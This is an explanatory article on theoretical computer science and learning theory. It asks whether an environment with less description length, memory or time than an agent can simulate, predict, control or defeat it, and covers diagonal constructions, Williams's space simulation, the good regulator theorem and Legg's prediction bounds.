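# Can a finite environment simulate or defeat agents whose complexity exceeds its information capacity?

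## What does it mean for an environment to hold less than an agent?

An agent is a system that receives inputs and returns actions or predictions. Its environment is whatever produces those inputs and the rewards that come with them, such as a program, an opponent in a game, or a whole world. These definitions allow the environment to be smaller than the agent. For example, a chess engine that fills a data centre can play against a twenty-line program. Can such an environment run the agent, predict it, make it lose, or gain any information about it? Algorithmic information theory (the study of how short a description can be), game theory, cryptography and learning theory have each addressed part of this question. Their results can look contradictory because the fields measure size differently.

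### Agent and environment in a loop

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the setup that much of the theory uses. The agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action from a finite list. Formally, given the whole history so far, the agent is a rule π that gives a probability to every possible next action, and the environment is a rule μ that gives a probability to every possible next observation and reward. The value V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward.

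The Two Coins Game is an example. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent must say how many heads will show before they settle. If the agent is right, it keeps the dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best agent always says "one" and earns an average of 50 cents a round. A larger agent could also keep a tally in case the coins are biased, but with fair coins the tally wouldn't increase its earnings.

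Both π and μ map histories to probabilities, so one can measure them on the same scale, and there are several scales to choose from.

### Four measures of size

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has a tiny K because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such short program, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than the string itself, which for c = 10 is fewer than one in a thousand.

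For an agent or an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that carries out its rule. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. A difference of a few bits between agent and environment is therefore not meaningful, though a difference of a million bits usually is. No program can compute K in general, but the length of any program that prints a string x is an upper bound on K(x).

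Working memory is the number of bits a machine can hold while it runs. A machine with S bits of working memory can be in at most 2^S states. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, whose next state and output depend only on its current state and input. For example, a turnstile is a finite automaton with two states, "locked" and "unlocked", that responds to coins and pushes.

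Computing time per step is the number of elementary operations performed between an input and the reply. Theorists mostly study how this number grows with the input length n. They treat polynomial growth, like n^2 or n^3, as feasible and exponential growth, like 2^n, as infeasible.

Random bits are coin flips that reach the machine from outside. They need their own measure because a program that copies out coin flips is very short, yet a thousand flips will almost surely have a description length near a thousand bits. A deterministic program of m bits that receives no input cannot produce output much more complex than itself, because about m bits, plus the few needed to say where to stop, are enough to describe that output. Legg and Hutter accordingly count a coin-tossing environment as simple, because a short program can specify the probabilities even though none can produce the endless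 sequence of flips.

### Finite machines repeat themselves

A deterministic machine with S bits of memory has at most 2^S states. If it receives no inputs or random bits, its present state fixes its next state. Its starting state and the states after each of its first 2^S steps form a sequence of 2^S + 1 states, so at least one state must appear twice. After the second appearance, the machine repeats what it did after the first, and it continues in the same loop forever.

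With S = 10 there are 1,024 states, so a state must repeat by step 1,024. A 10-bit counter takes all 1,024 steps, counting from 0 to 1,023 and then returning to 0. Another machine might pass through 24 states that it never revisits and then cycle through the other 1,000, or stay in a single state from the third step on. The bound is exact, but it has little practical use for machines of any ordinary size. A million bits of memory allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long, and a loop of that length would still be running after the stars had burned out.

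An agent receives inputs from its environment, but the two together form a closed system. If both are deterministic and hold A and E bits respectively, the pair must repeat a state within 2^(A+E) steps. A machine that receives inputs can keep doing new things as long as the inputs are new, but it cannot distinguish more histories than it has states. For example, a 10-bit machine has 1,024 states, while there are 2,048 possible 11-bit input histories, so at least two of those histories must leave it in the same state. After either one, it will respond identically to the same later inputs.

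A machine can have a short description length and still need unlimited memory. For example, a short program can print the digits of π forever, but it uses more and more memory as it runs. A machine with fixed memory and no input eventually falls into a loop, so its output ends in a repeating block. A number whose digits end in a repeating block is a ratio of two integers, and π is not, so no finite automaton of any size can print all its digits.

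A lookup table, by contrast, needs a lot of memory and very little computation. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), imagines a table of every possible conversation between two people, up to a length of 10^20 bits, with the reply that one of them would give stored beside each. The table is finite, so a finite automaton could contain it. The automaton could carry on any conversation up to that length just by finding the right entry and reading off the reply. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the same tradeoff, in which enough memory reduces computation to a minimum. However, the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe.

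Such a table may still have a short description. If a compact program gives the same replies, a slightly longer program can print the whole table by running the compact one on every history. Aaronson considers the speculation that nothing does much better than the table in time, memory or program length. He finds no compelling evidence for it and little hope of proving it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned only from the rules of its games and from playing itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, while the trained model is large. By description length, then, the trained agent is hardly bigger than the rules plus the training program and its random seed. Recovering the agent from that description means repeating the whole training run. An environment with too little memory to store AlphaZero might easily have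 room for a complete description of it.

### Simulate, predict, defeat, test

Simulating an agent means reproducing what it would output for every input it could receive, while predicting it only requires getting its actual outputs right, by any method. Suppose an agent always answers 1, except that it answers 0 after one particular 100-bit password. A simulator has to contain the password, but a predictor that always outputs 1 does not, and it is right in every environment where the password never appears.

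An environment μ defeats an agent π if some other agent π′ would do clearly better in μ, meaning that V(π′, μ) exceeds V(π, μ) by a margin set in advance. The comparison is necessary because failure alone is not evidence about the agent. No agent can leave a maze with no exit, whether it is a mouse or a supercomputer. Legg and Hutter describe the reverse case, an environment with a rich and complicated structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its description is long, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. Neither environment can defeat any agent, because all agents have the same value in it.

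An environment can defeat an intelligent agent in this sense while a less intelligent one survives. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. A sensible agent will have settled on "yes" well before the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". An agent not intelligent enough to see the pattern may say "no" and live. The questioner needs only five bits of memory to count to twenty, and that is enough to defeat every quick learner.

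To test an agent is to learn something true about it from its answers to chosen inputs. The examiner, a person or program, chooses the inputs and judges the answers, and may not need to simulate the agent or predict what it will answer. For example, an examiner can ask for the factors of a large number without knowing them, and check the answer with one multiplication.

### The guessing game

The standard environment for many of these questions is the game of matching pennies. In each round, one player picks a bit, 0 or 1, and the other guesses it. The guesser wins the round if the bits match; otherwise the picker does. Both then learn the result and play again. A player's score is the share of rounds they win, and the agent may play either role. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) extends the score to endless play, where this share may never settle, by averaging the lowest and highest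 levels to which it keeps returning.

A player who flips a fair coin each round wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players flip coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A coin-flipping picker therefore defeats nobody, since no agent could average better than half against it. But if the picker is deterministic, an agent that contains a copy of its program guesses every bit correctly. An agent that is right only half the time against a deterministic picker is thus heavily defeated, even though its score is the same as against the coin.

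Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* uses a stricter standard of success. A guesser learns to predict a picker if it never guesses wrong from some round on, and a picker learns to evade a guesser if it always escapes from some round on. Reversing every bit that a guessing program outputs produces a picking program that is as good at escaping as the original was at matching.

Brand and Dowe trace the game to Scriven, who used it to argue that human beings are unpredictable by nature, and to Lewis and Richardson, who refuted the argument. Claude Shannon considered the game in 1953 in connection with a "mind-reading machine". Experimental evidence also counts against Scriven's view. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, built a program that beat 90% of the volunteers who played against it. The volunteers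 had brains vastly larger than the program, but they presumably lacked a good supply of random bits, since any of them could have stayed level on average by flipping a coin to choose each move.

### Short seeds that look like coins

A deterministic picker can still look like a random coin flip to a guesser with limited computing time. Cryptography makes this exact with two notions, the first of which is the one-way function, which is quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) defines one-way functions using a test in which an inverter sees only f(x), the function's output on a random n-bit input x. Any polynomial-time inverter must have a negligible chance of finding an input that yields f(x), meaning that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial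 in n.

Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems have no quick method of solution even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. But the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, and Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it does not apply to NP problems in general.

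A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues cite an equivalent condition that fits the guessing game directly: no polynomial-time guesser that has seen the bits so far can get the next one right noticeably more than half the time. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do.

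A pseudorandom generator's output has a short description, since the seed and the generator suffice to print it. Mazor and colleagues use this in an example where they stretch a random n-bit seed to 2n bits and write the seed at the end. A compressor that reads the whole 3n-bit string needs to keep only the last n bits. A polynomial-time program that must predict the string from left to right doesn't see the seed until the end, and if one-way functions exist, its total loss exceeds the ideal by nearly n bits.

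*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if pseudorandom generators do not exist, then for any efficient player who uses at most n − 1 random bits over n rounds of matching pennies, there is an efficient opponent with a positive expected gain.

### One agent or all of them

Suppose an agent always guesses 1. A picker that always picks 0 wins every round, and its program is one line long. The same picker loses every round to an agent that always guesses 0. Showing that each agent loses to some small environment is therefore a much weaker result than showing that one small environment defeats every agent up to a given size.

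For deterministic pickers, the stronger result requires a minimum program length. Suppose the picker's program has m bits. An agent can contain a copy of that program, plus a fixed number c of bits of instructions for guessing whatever the copy picks. This agent has m + c bits and wins every round. A deterministic picker that defeats every agent of up to n bits must therefore be longer than n − c bits.

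A similar result holds for computing time. Hibbard proves that for any computable time limit, there is a guesser that learns to predict every picker working within that limit. In each round, the guesser runs all picker programs up to a length that grows as the rounds go on, discards those that do not fit the record so far, and copies the first one left. This takes far more time than the limit allows any one picker.

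So the original question becomes several, each with its own measure:

- Can an environment run an agent whose program is longer than its own, or whose working memory is larger?
- Given one particular agent, how short can the program of an environment that defeats it be? The main tool here is the diagonal construction, an environment that works out what the agent will do and makes that choice wrong.
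- How much can a single environment of n bits cost an agent that learns, and how much more memory or time does a player need to outguess every opponent of a given size?
- Can a few secret random bits make up for a large disadvantage in memory or computing time?
- Can a predictor with less computing time than the agent still get the agent's actual choices right?
- What can an examiner find out about an agent that has more memory, or computes faster, than the examiner does?
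- Which of the answers survive for an embedded agent, one that is itself a part of the environment it acts in?

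## Can an environment run an agent larger than itself?

The answer depends on how size is measured. If it is measured by description length, an environment can't run an agent much larger than itself unless it receives the agent's program as an input. If the environment's program contains a simulator of the agent, adding c bits of instructions for finding that simulator and passing inputs to it gives a program for the agent. So the agent's description length, K(agent), is at most K(environment) + c. If size is measured by working memory, an environment can sometimes run an agent larger than itself, because it can reproduce the agent's behaviour without storing everything the agent stores.

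### Counting states

Suppose the agent is a finite automaton that receives one bit per round and returns one bit. Call two input histories equivalent if the agent would give the same outputs after either, whatever inputs came next. Let N be the number of equivalence classes.

A simulator needs at least N states. Suppose it has fewer, and one history from each of the N classes is fed to a fresh copy of it. Two of these histories must leave it in the same state, so it then responds identically to any continuation. But because the two histories come from different classes, the agent's outputs differ on some continuation, and there the simulator is wrong after at least one of them.

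N states are also enough. For any next input, all histories in a class lead to the same output and the same new class, so a simulator only needs to track the current class. N is therefore the number of states in the smallest automaton that behaves like the agent, and a simulator needs at least log₂ N bits of memory. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the original version of this theorem in 1957, for automata that accept or reject strings.

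For example, an agent might answer each input with the bit it received two rounds earlier, starting as if it had already received two zeros. Its next two outputs always repeat the last two bits it received, so the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 belong to four different classes. A simulator with three states must be in the same state after at least two of these histories. If those are 01 and 10, the simulator's next output is the same after both, but the agent's is 0 after 01 and 1 after 10. Four states are enough, one for each possible pair of recent bits.

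An agent that repeats each input a million rounds later needs 2^1,000,000 states, which take a million bits of memory, though its program is only a few lines long. An environment with 999,999 bits could hold that program but could not simulate the agent. A faster processor would not help, because the environment would have too little memory even with unlimited computing time.

### Ways to use less memory

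The smallest automaton equivalent to an agent may have far fewer states than the agent. For example, if an agent keeps a log of its last billion inputs but never reads it, a simulator can leave out the log. Given a list of the agent's states, a simple procedure finds this smallest automaton. It first discards any state that no input history reaches, then groups the remaining states by the outputs they give to each possible next input. Whenever some input takes two states in one group to different groups, the procedure separates them, and it repeats this until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state. The difficulty is the length of the list, since an agent with 100 bits of memory can have 2^100 states.

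An environment also chooses the inputs it sends, and it needs replies only to those. If it sends only zeros to the million-round echo agent, every reply is zero, and the environment can produce these replies without any memory. More generally, an environment that will send one fixed sequence of T inputs can replace the agent with a list of T replies. This is prediction rather than simulation, because the list doesn't give the agent's replies to any other inputs. The counting argument still applies, but only to the histories and continuations that the environment might send.

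A simulator that may make some mistakes can be smaller too, but how much smaller depends heavily on the agent. The agent with the 100-bit password is easy to approximate, since a program that always answers 1 is wrong after only one of the 2^100 possible 100-bit histories. The echo agent is much harder. Suppose its inputs are coin flips and its delay is k rounds. A simulator that stores every other input and guesses the rest needs about half the agent's memory and is right 75% of the time. Better coding could reduce the errors, but by Shannon's theory of lossy compression, a simulator with error rate ε needs at least k(1 − h(ε)) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With half the agent's memory, the error rate therefore can't fall below about 11%.

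### Recomputing instead of storing

A machine can also discard intermediate results and recompute them later. This matters most for agents that compute for a long time before each reply. The usual theoretical model is the multitape Turing machine, which has a fixed number of tapes divided into cells. At each step, a head on each tape reads and rewrites one cell and can then move to a neighbouring cell. In t steps, the machine can visit at most about t cells on each tape, so a simulator that copies the tapes needs memory of order t.

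John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that memory of order t / log t is enough to simulate any t-step computation of a multitape Turing machine. That remained the best general result for almost fifty years, until Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that memory of order √(t log t) is enough. For t = 10^12, ignoring constant factors, the 1977 method needs about 25 billion cells and Williams's needs about 6.3 million.

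Williams cuts the run into time blocks of b steps and each tape into tape blocks of b cells. A head can't travel more than b cells during a time block, so each time block involves only a few tape blocks. To work out what happens in one time block, the simulator needs the machine's state at the end of the previous one and the contents of the relevant tape blocks when the machine last left them. It can recompute each of these from earlier time blocks, back to the start. These dependencies form a tree with about t/b levels and the final time block at the root. Each node has a small fixed number of children and a value about b bits long.

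Recomputing one branch at a time saves no memory, because the simulator holds b bits at each of t/b levels, which is t bits again. An algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 does save memory, evaluating such a tree in space of order b + (t/b) log b. As the open-problem page *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]* explains, the algorithm reuses one workspace by adding intermediate values to data that is still in use, and it can subtract them later. The first term grows with b and the second shrinks, and they balance when b is about √(t log t). For t = 10^12, this means about 158,000 time blocks of 6.3 million steps each.

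The simulator must also determine which tape blocks the heads visit. It tries every possible pattern of head movements between blocks, one at a time. If the recomputed run contradicts the pattern, the tree returns a failure signal and the simulator tries the next one.

This takes an enormous amount of time. Even with two children per node, a tree of 158,000 levels has about 2^158,000 nodes. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives an explicit running time of 2^O(√t) for a related method, which needs only about √t cells of free memory but also uses memory that already holds other data, restoring that data afterwards. An environment that must reply within a second can't use either method. But an agent that just waits for its next input may be unable to tell how long the environment took.

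Recomputing does not get around the counting bound, because the simulator must be able to read the old inputs again. In Williams's theorem, the input stays readable throughout and doesn't count as memory. If an echo agent's inputs come from coin flips, the simulator has to store them. If the environment instead picks the inputs by a simple deterministic rule, it can regenerate them from the starting point. The rule and the agent then form one closed computation. If that computation takes t steps on a multitape machine, memory of order √(t log t) is enough to recompute the agent's latest reply from the beginning. For an agent that uses a billion cells, this saves memory in runs shorter than roughly 10^16 steps, again ignoring constants. In longer runs, copying the agent's tapes takes less memory.

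Williams's bound was still the record for multitape machines in August 2026, according to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, and nobody has proved that a much better one is impossible. Two announced advances have failed. In January 2026, Nye withdrew a preprint that claimed a bound of √t. In April, Asadi and Cleve withdrew *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) because of an error. It had announced a fast tree-evaluation algorithm that used little memory.

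There has been more progress on other kinds of machine. Shalunov (2026) showed that memory of order √(s log s) is enough to evaluate a circuit of s logic gates. For single-tape Turing machines, Hopcroft and Ullman showed in 1968 that memory of order √t is enough to simulate t steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) improved this to about t^(2/5), which is about 63,000 cells for 10^12 steps.

Ordinary computers can access any memory address directly, and Williams's 2025 proof covers them only if the simulator can work out the sequence of addresses without following the whole computation. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced further results with Danil Sibgatullin that go beyond multitape machines.

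### Agents that no smaller memory can run

The space hierarchy theorem limits all such savings. Let r and s be two memory bounds that depend on the length of the input. If s grows strictly faster than r and is easy to compute, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in memory s but not in memory r.

The proof is a diagonal construction. An agent with memory s takes the text of any program as input, runs the program on that text using only memory r, and gives the opposite answer. Because the program might run forever, the agent counts the program's steps and stops once the count exceeds the number of states that memory r allows. The agent has room for the simulation and the step counter because s is larger than r. No program with memory r can simulate this agent, because every such program gives a different answer from the agent when the input is the program's own text.

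Together with Williams's theorem, this implies that such agents must also be slow. Suppose an agent with memory s answered every input within s^1.8 steps. Then it could be simulated with memory of order √(s^1.8 log s), which is s^0.9 times a small logarithmic factor and grows more slowly than s. But by the hierarchy theorem, some agents need memory of order s, so these must take more than s^1.8 steps on some inputs. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. Williams gives the concrete example of deciding whether a given program halts on a given input without using more than k cells.

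The hierarchy theorem is about growth with input length, so it doesn't give the number of states needed to run a single agent of fixed size. For a finite automaton, that number is still exactly the number of states in the smallest equivalent automaton.

### A world that simulates itself

The limiting case is a world containing a computer that simulates the whole world, including the computer, which is impossible if the computer's memory is fixed and finite. Suppose the computer has n possible states and its surroundings have w, where w is at least 2. The world then has nw possible states, which is more than n, so the computer cannot hold a different record for each.

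Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a world can simulate itself if the computer's memory can grow without limit. In Wolpert's framework, the computer's surroundings have a finite number of states, but the computer can always add more memory, so the computer and the whole world both have infinitely many possible states. Each state of the world can be labeled with a different state of the computer, just as each whole number can be paired with a different even number.

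Under Wolpert's definition, world A simulates world B if, for every starting state of B and every later time, A can be set up so that its computer halts with a record of B's state at that time. The setup may differ for each starting state and time. The proof that a world can simulate itself requires two assumptions: that a Turing machine could compute how the world evolves, which Wolpert calls the physical Church–Turing thesis, and that the world contains a universal computer, one that can run any program.

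The simulated world contains a computer running the same simulation, which contains another computer, and so on, so there seems to be an infinite regress. Wolpert answers this with Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows how to write a program that obtains its own text and computes with it. A program that prints itself is a simple example. In the self-simulation, the program computes the future of a world whose computer starts out with that same program. Each further level needs at least one step to begin, so only finitely many have begun at any given time. The simulation also runs more slowly than the world around it. Someone watching it would see their own past, though Wolpert notes that nobody inside could detect the delay by experiment.

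The theorem applies to deterministic worlds that evolve in discrete steps, and a "world" may be a simplified description of part of a universe. Wolpert takes no position on whether our universe meets the assumptions. For a small environment, the assumption of unlimited memory matters most, because the counting argument applies whenever memory has a fixed limit.

### Does controlling an agent require a model of it?

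An environment might be able to steer an agent that it can't run. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, has two well-known results about what a controller needs. The first is W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Let D be a disturbance, R the controller's response and Z the outcome. The entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) measures, in bits, how widely the outcomes vary, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Assume that for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

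H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The derivation starts from the fact that the outcome identifies the disturbance once the response is known, so H(Z | R) = H(D | R). Knowing R can't increase the entropy of Z on average, so H(Z) ≥ H(D | R). Knowing R can also remove at most H(R) bits of uncertainty about D, so H(D | R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

For example, let the disturbance be a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight equally likely, so that H(D) is 3 bits. The controller may add either 0 or 4, and the outcome is the remainder after dividing the sum by 8. If the controller adds 4 whenever the disturbance is 4 or more, the outcome stays between 0 and 3 and has 2 bits of entropy. No controller can do better with only two responses, because a choice between them carries at most 1 bit.

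When an environment controls an agent, the agent's actions are the disturbance. The assumption behind the law often fails in this case because many different actions lead to the same outcome. In a locked room, for instance, every movement the agent makes leaves it inside the room. So an environment with a single response, and therefore H(R) = 0, can confine an agent with any number of possible actions.

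The second result is the "good regulator" theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their setup, events S occur in the rest of the system, and a regulator chooses responses R with probabilities that may depend on the event. The event and the response together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy H(Z). Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same event, so they follow a function h from S to R.

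The proof first shows that all the responses an optimal regulator might give to an event lead to the same outcome. Suppose some responses to an event led to outcome z₁ and others to z₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would lower its entropy, H(Z). (Moving two outcomes from 50–50 to 60–40, for instance, lowers it from 1 bit to about 0.97.) So the regulator would not have been optimal. Since all the responses to an event lead to the same outcome, one can keep a single response for each event and drop the rest without changing H(Z), which makes the regulator a function from events to responses.

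The theorem's proof supports much less than Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* claims. That page presents the theorem as a stronger version of Ashby's law, in which a regulator needs enough variety and must also be, or contain, a model of the system. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Counting as a "model" also requires very little, because a function from events to responses can send every event to the same response. A regulator that always does the same thing is therefore a model of any system in which doing so is optimal. Researchers in artificial life have also built many apparent counterexamples, agents that carry out their tasks with no evident internal model.

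In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. They describe the regulator and the system as two deterministic machines that exchange signals, and label some combinations of their states "good". The regulator succeeds if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once in it.

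For any state x of the regulator, let ψ(x) be the set of system states that appear with x in that collection. An observer can treat ψ(x) as the regulator's belief that the system is in one of those states. Virgo and colleagues show that after each action and signal, the new belief includes every system state compatible with the old belief and the signal, as a careful reasoner's would, although it may not use all the available information. The regulator can be said to have a model in the sense that an observer can consistently attribute one to it.

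Such a model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the door is in one of the positions it can hold. A detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Many agents in artificial life lie between these extremes, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain the apparent counterexamples.

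The regulator in this theorem can also be an environment, with the agent as the system it regulates. Since ψ assigns one belief to each state, an environment with S bits of memory can have at most 2^S different beliefs about the agent. Whether that is enough depends on the goal. Suppose an environment must always display the bit that the million-round echo agent is about to output. If a third party chooses the agent's inputs, the environment must store the last million of them, which takes as much memory as a full simulator needs. If the environment chooses the inputs itself, it can send zeros from the start and always display a zero.

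## How short can an environment be and still defeat a given agent?

An environment that defeats a given agent never needs a description much longer than the agent's own, and it can be far shorter. Shane Legg proved the upper limit for agents that predict bits in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The environment prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the agent guesses each bit from the ones before it. The agent can be any program that always returns a guess, with no limit on time or memory. It learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg argues that the results also apply to reward-seeking agents, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

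### Flipping every guess

Legg's proof uses the diagonal construction. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the agent p guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so p is wrong in every round. The program that prints this sequence consists of p's program and a short loop that runs p on the bits so far and flips its guess. The loop is the same for every agent. If it is c bits long, the sequence has a description length of at most K(p) + c.

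For example, suppose an agent guesses whichever bit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 when the counts are level. It opens with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now level again and the same two steps repeat, which gives the sequence 101010…

A slightly better agent looks at the latest bit, finds the last time that bit came up before, and guesses whatever followed it then. If the bit has not come up before, the agent guesses 0. This agent soon learns 101010…, and it learns 111… too. The construction defeats it as follows:

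| Round | Bits so far | What followed the latest bit last time | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 11011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 110110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1101100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From round 4 on, the sequence repeats the block 1100. It had to start repeating eventually because this agent only needs to remember the latest bit and what last followed each bit, so it has a fixed number of states. An agent that looked at the last two bits would learn this sequence, but the construction would produce a different one for that agent.

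This is a defeat in the strict sense, because an agent that contains the printing program is barely longer than p and is always right. This works because the environment flips the guesses of its own copy of p. If it waited for the player's actual guess and flipped it, it would need no copy, but every agent would score zero, so it would defeat none of them.

The construction keeps the description short but saves no time. The program must compute p's guess before printing each bit, so if p takes an hour to guess, the environment takes slightly more than an hour. Legg points out that the theorem holds for measures of size that include time or memory, provided that flipping a bit takes little of either. Williams's method could sometimes save memory here, but it would be far too slow to be practical.

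### Large agents that lose to tiny environments

K(p) + c is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest environment that defeats p. Suppose an agent has a table with a guess for every history of up to 29 bits, and guesses 0 after any longer history. The table has about a billion entries, one bit each. If the entries were chosen by coin flips, the agent's description length is almost certainly close to a billion bits. An environment that prints 1 forever needs only a one-line program, but the agent guesses every bit wrong from round 31 on. Doubling the table would postpone this by one round.

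So a long description does not by itself protect an agent, nor does it make an environment hard to predict. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros forever. The sequence's description length can be arbitrarily large, but an agent that always guesses 0 learns to predict it.

### An agent that outlasts every shorter environment

The extra bits can help if they hold the right information. Legg proves that for every n, some agent of about n + 2 log₂ n bits learns every sequence with a description of at most n bits.

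Some programs of up to n bits print endless sequences, while the rest stop or get stuck after a finite number of bits. The agent has a built-in number h, the count of programs up to this length that print endless sequences. After seeing k bits, the agent runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each printed at least k + 1 bits. It looks among these h for a program whose first k output bits match what it has seen, and guesses that program's next output bit. If several match, it uses the first in a fixed order.

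Programs that get stuck can mislead the agent early on. But there are only finitely many of them, so k eventually exceeds the length of the longest finite output. From then on, the h programs that reach k + 1 bits are exactly the endless ones. Once k is also large enough that their distinct sequences differ within the first k bits, only programs that print the true sequence still match, and the agent makes no more mistakes.

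The agent needs h to know when to stop waiting. Without it, the agent could wait forever for a stuck program, or give up on a slow one that was about to print the right bit. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the agent's program.

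An agent that learns every sequence of description length up to n cannot have a program much shorter than n bits. Let p be such an agent. The diagonal construction gives a sequence that p never learns, so the description length of that sequence must be more than n. But it is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be more than n − c. The shortest agent that no environment of up to n bits can defeat is therefore about n bits long.

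This also shows that no program can compute h from n. If one could, the agent would only have to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the agent would be shorter than the theorem allows.

Legg derives a further limit from the same bound. For any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular agent learns all sequences of description length up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for the first one about a given large n and print the agent it names. That program would need only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, but the bound requires the agent's description length to be more than n − c, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. So there are agents that no 2,000-bit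 environment can defeat, but such a system cannot prove that a particular program is one of them.

Such an agent is safe only eventually, because Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number of early mistakes. Limiting that number requires a guaranteed maximum, called a mistake bound.

### One environment against every shorter agent

A single environment can also stop every agent below a given length from learning. Legg proves that for every n, there is a sequence with a description length of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that no agent shorter than n bits learns. This is close to the minimum of n − c bits, where c is a constant.

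The proof applies the diagonal construction to a "meta-predictor". This agent contains the number of valid predictors among the programs shorter than n bits, and uses that number to identify them. In each round, it copies the guess of the predictor that would have made the fewest mistakes so far. The construction makes every guess of the meta-predictor wrong, so the predictor with the fewest mistakes always gains another. All the predictors' mistake counts therefore grow without limit.

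With N predictors in the pool, though, the argument only shows that each makes at least one mistake per N rounds on average. Since N can be close to 2^n, an agent could keep making occasional mistakes forever and still score almost perfectly. Replacing "copy the best so far" with a suitable weighted vote guarantees that every predictor in the pool is eventually wrong close to half the time or more.

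Sequences that no short agent learns are also very slow to compute. Legg shows that one fixed agent learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce once n is large enough. Any sequence that this agent fails to learn must therefore take at least 2^n steps for infinitely many n, and the same holds for faster-growing limits such as 2^(2^n). Hibbard compares this with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations so far. Since 2^n passes that number at about n = 400, Hibbard concludes that Legg's fixed agent could learn any sequence that our universe can generate, although the universe couldn't run that agent either.

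### What an agent gains by flipping coins

The diagonal construction relies on knowing what the agent will guess, so an agent can do better by guessing at random. But if the environment always chooses the bit that the agent is less likely to guess, the agent's chance of being right never exceeds one half. For example, if the agent guesses 1 with probability 0.7 after some history, the environment can choose 0, and the agent is then right with probability 0.3.

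In Legg's version, the environment estimates these probabilities by simulating the agent. With 10,000 simulated guesses, the estimate is typically within about 0.005 of the true value. The environment may choose the wrong bit when the probability is very close to one half, but then the agent's chance of being right is only slightly above one half. For example, if the environment mistakes a probability of 0.502 for 0.498, the agent has a 50.2% chance of being right in that round.

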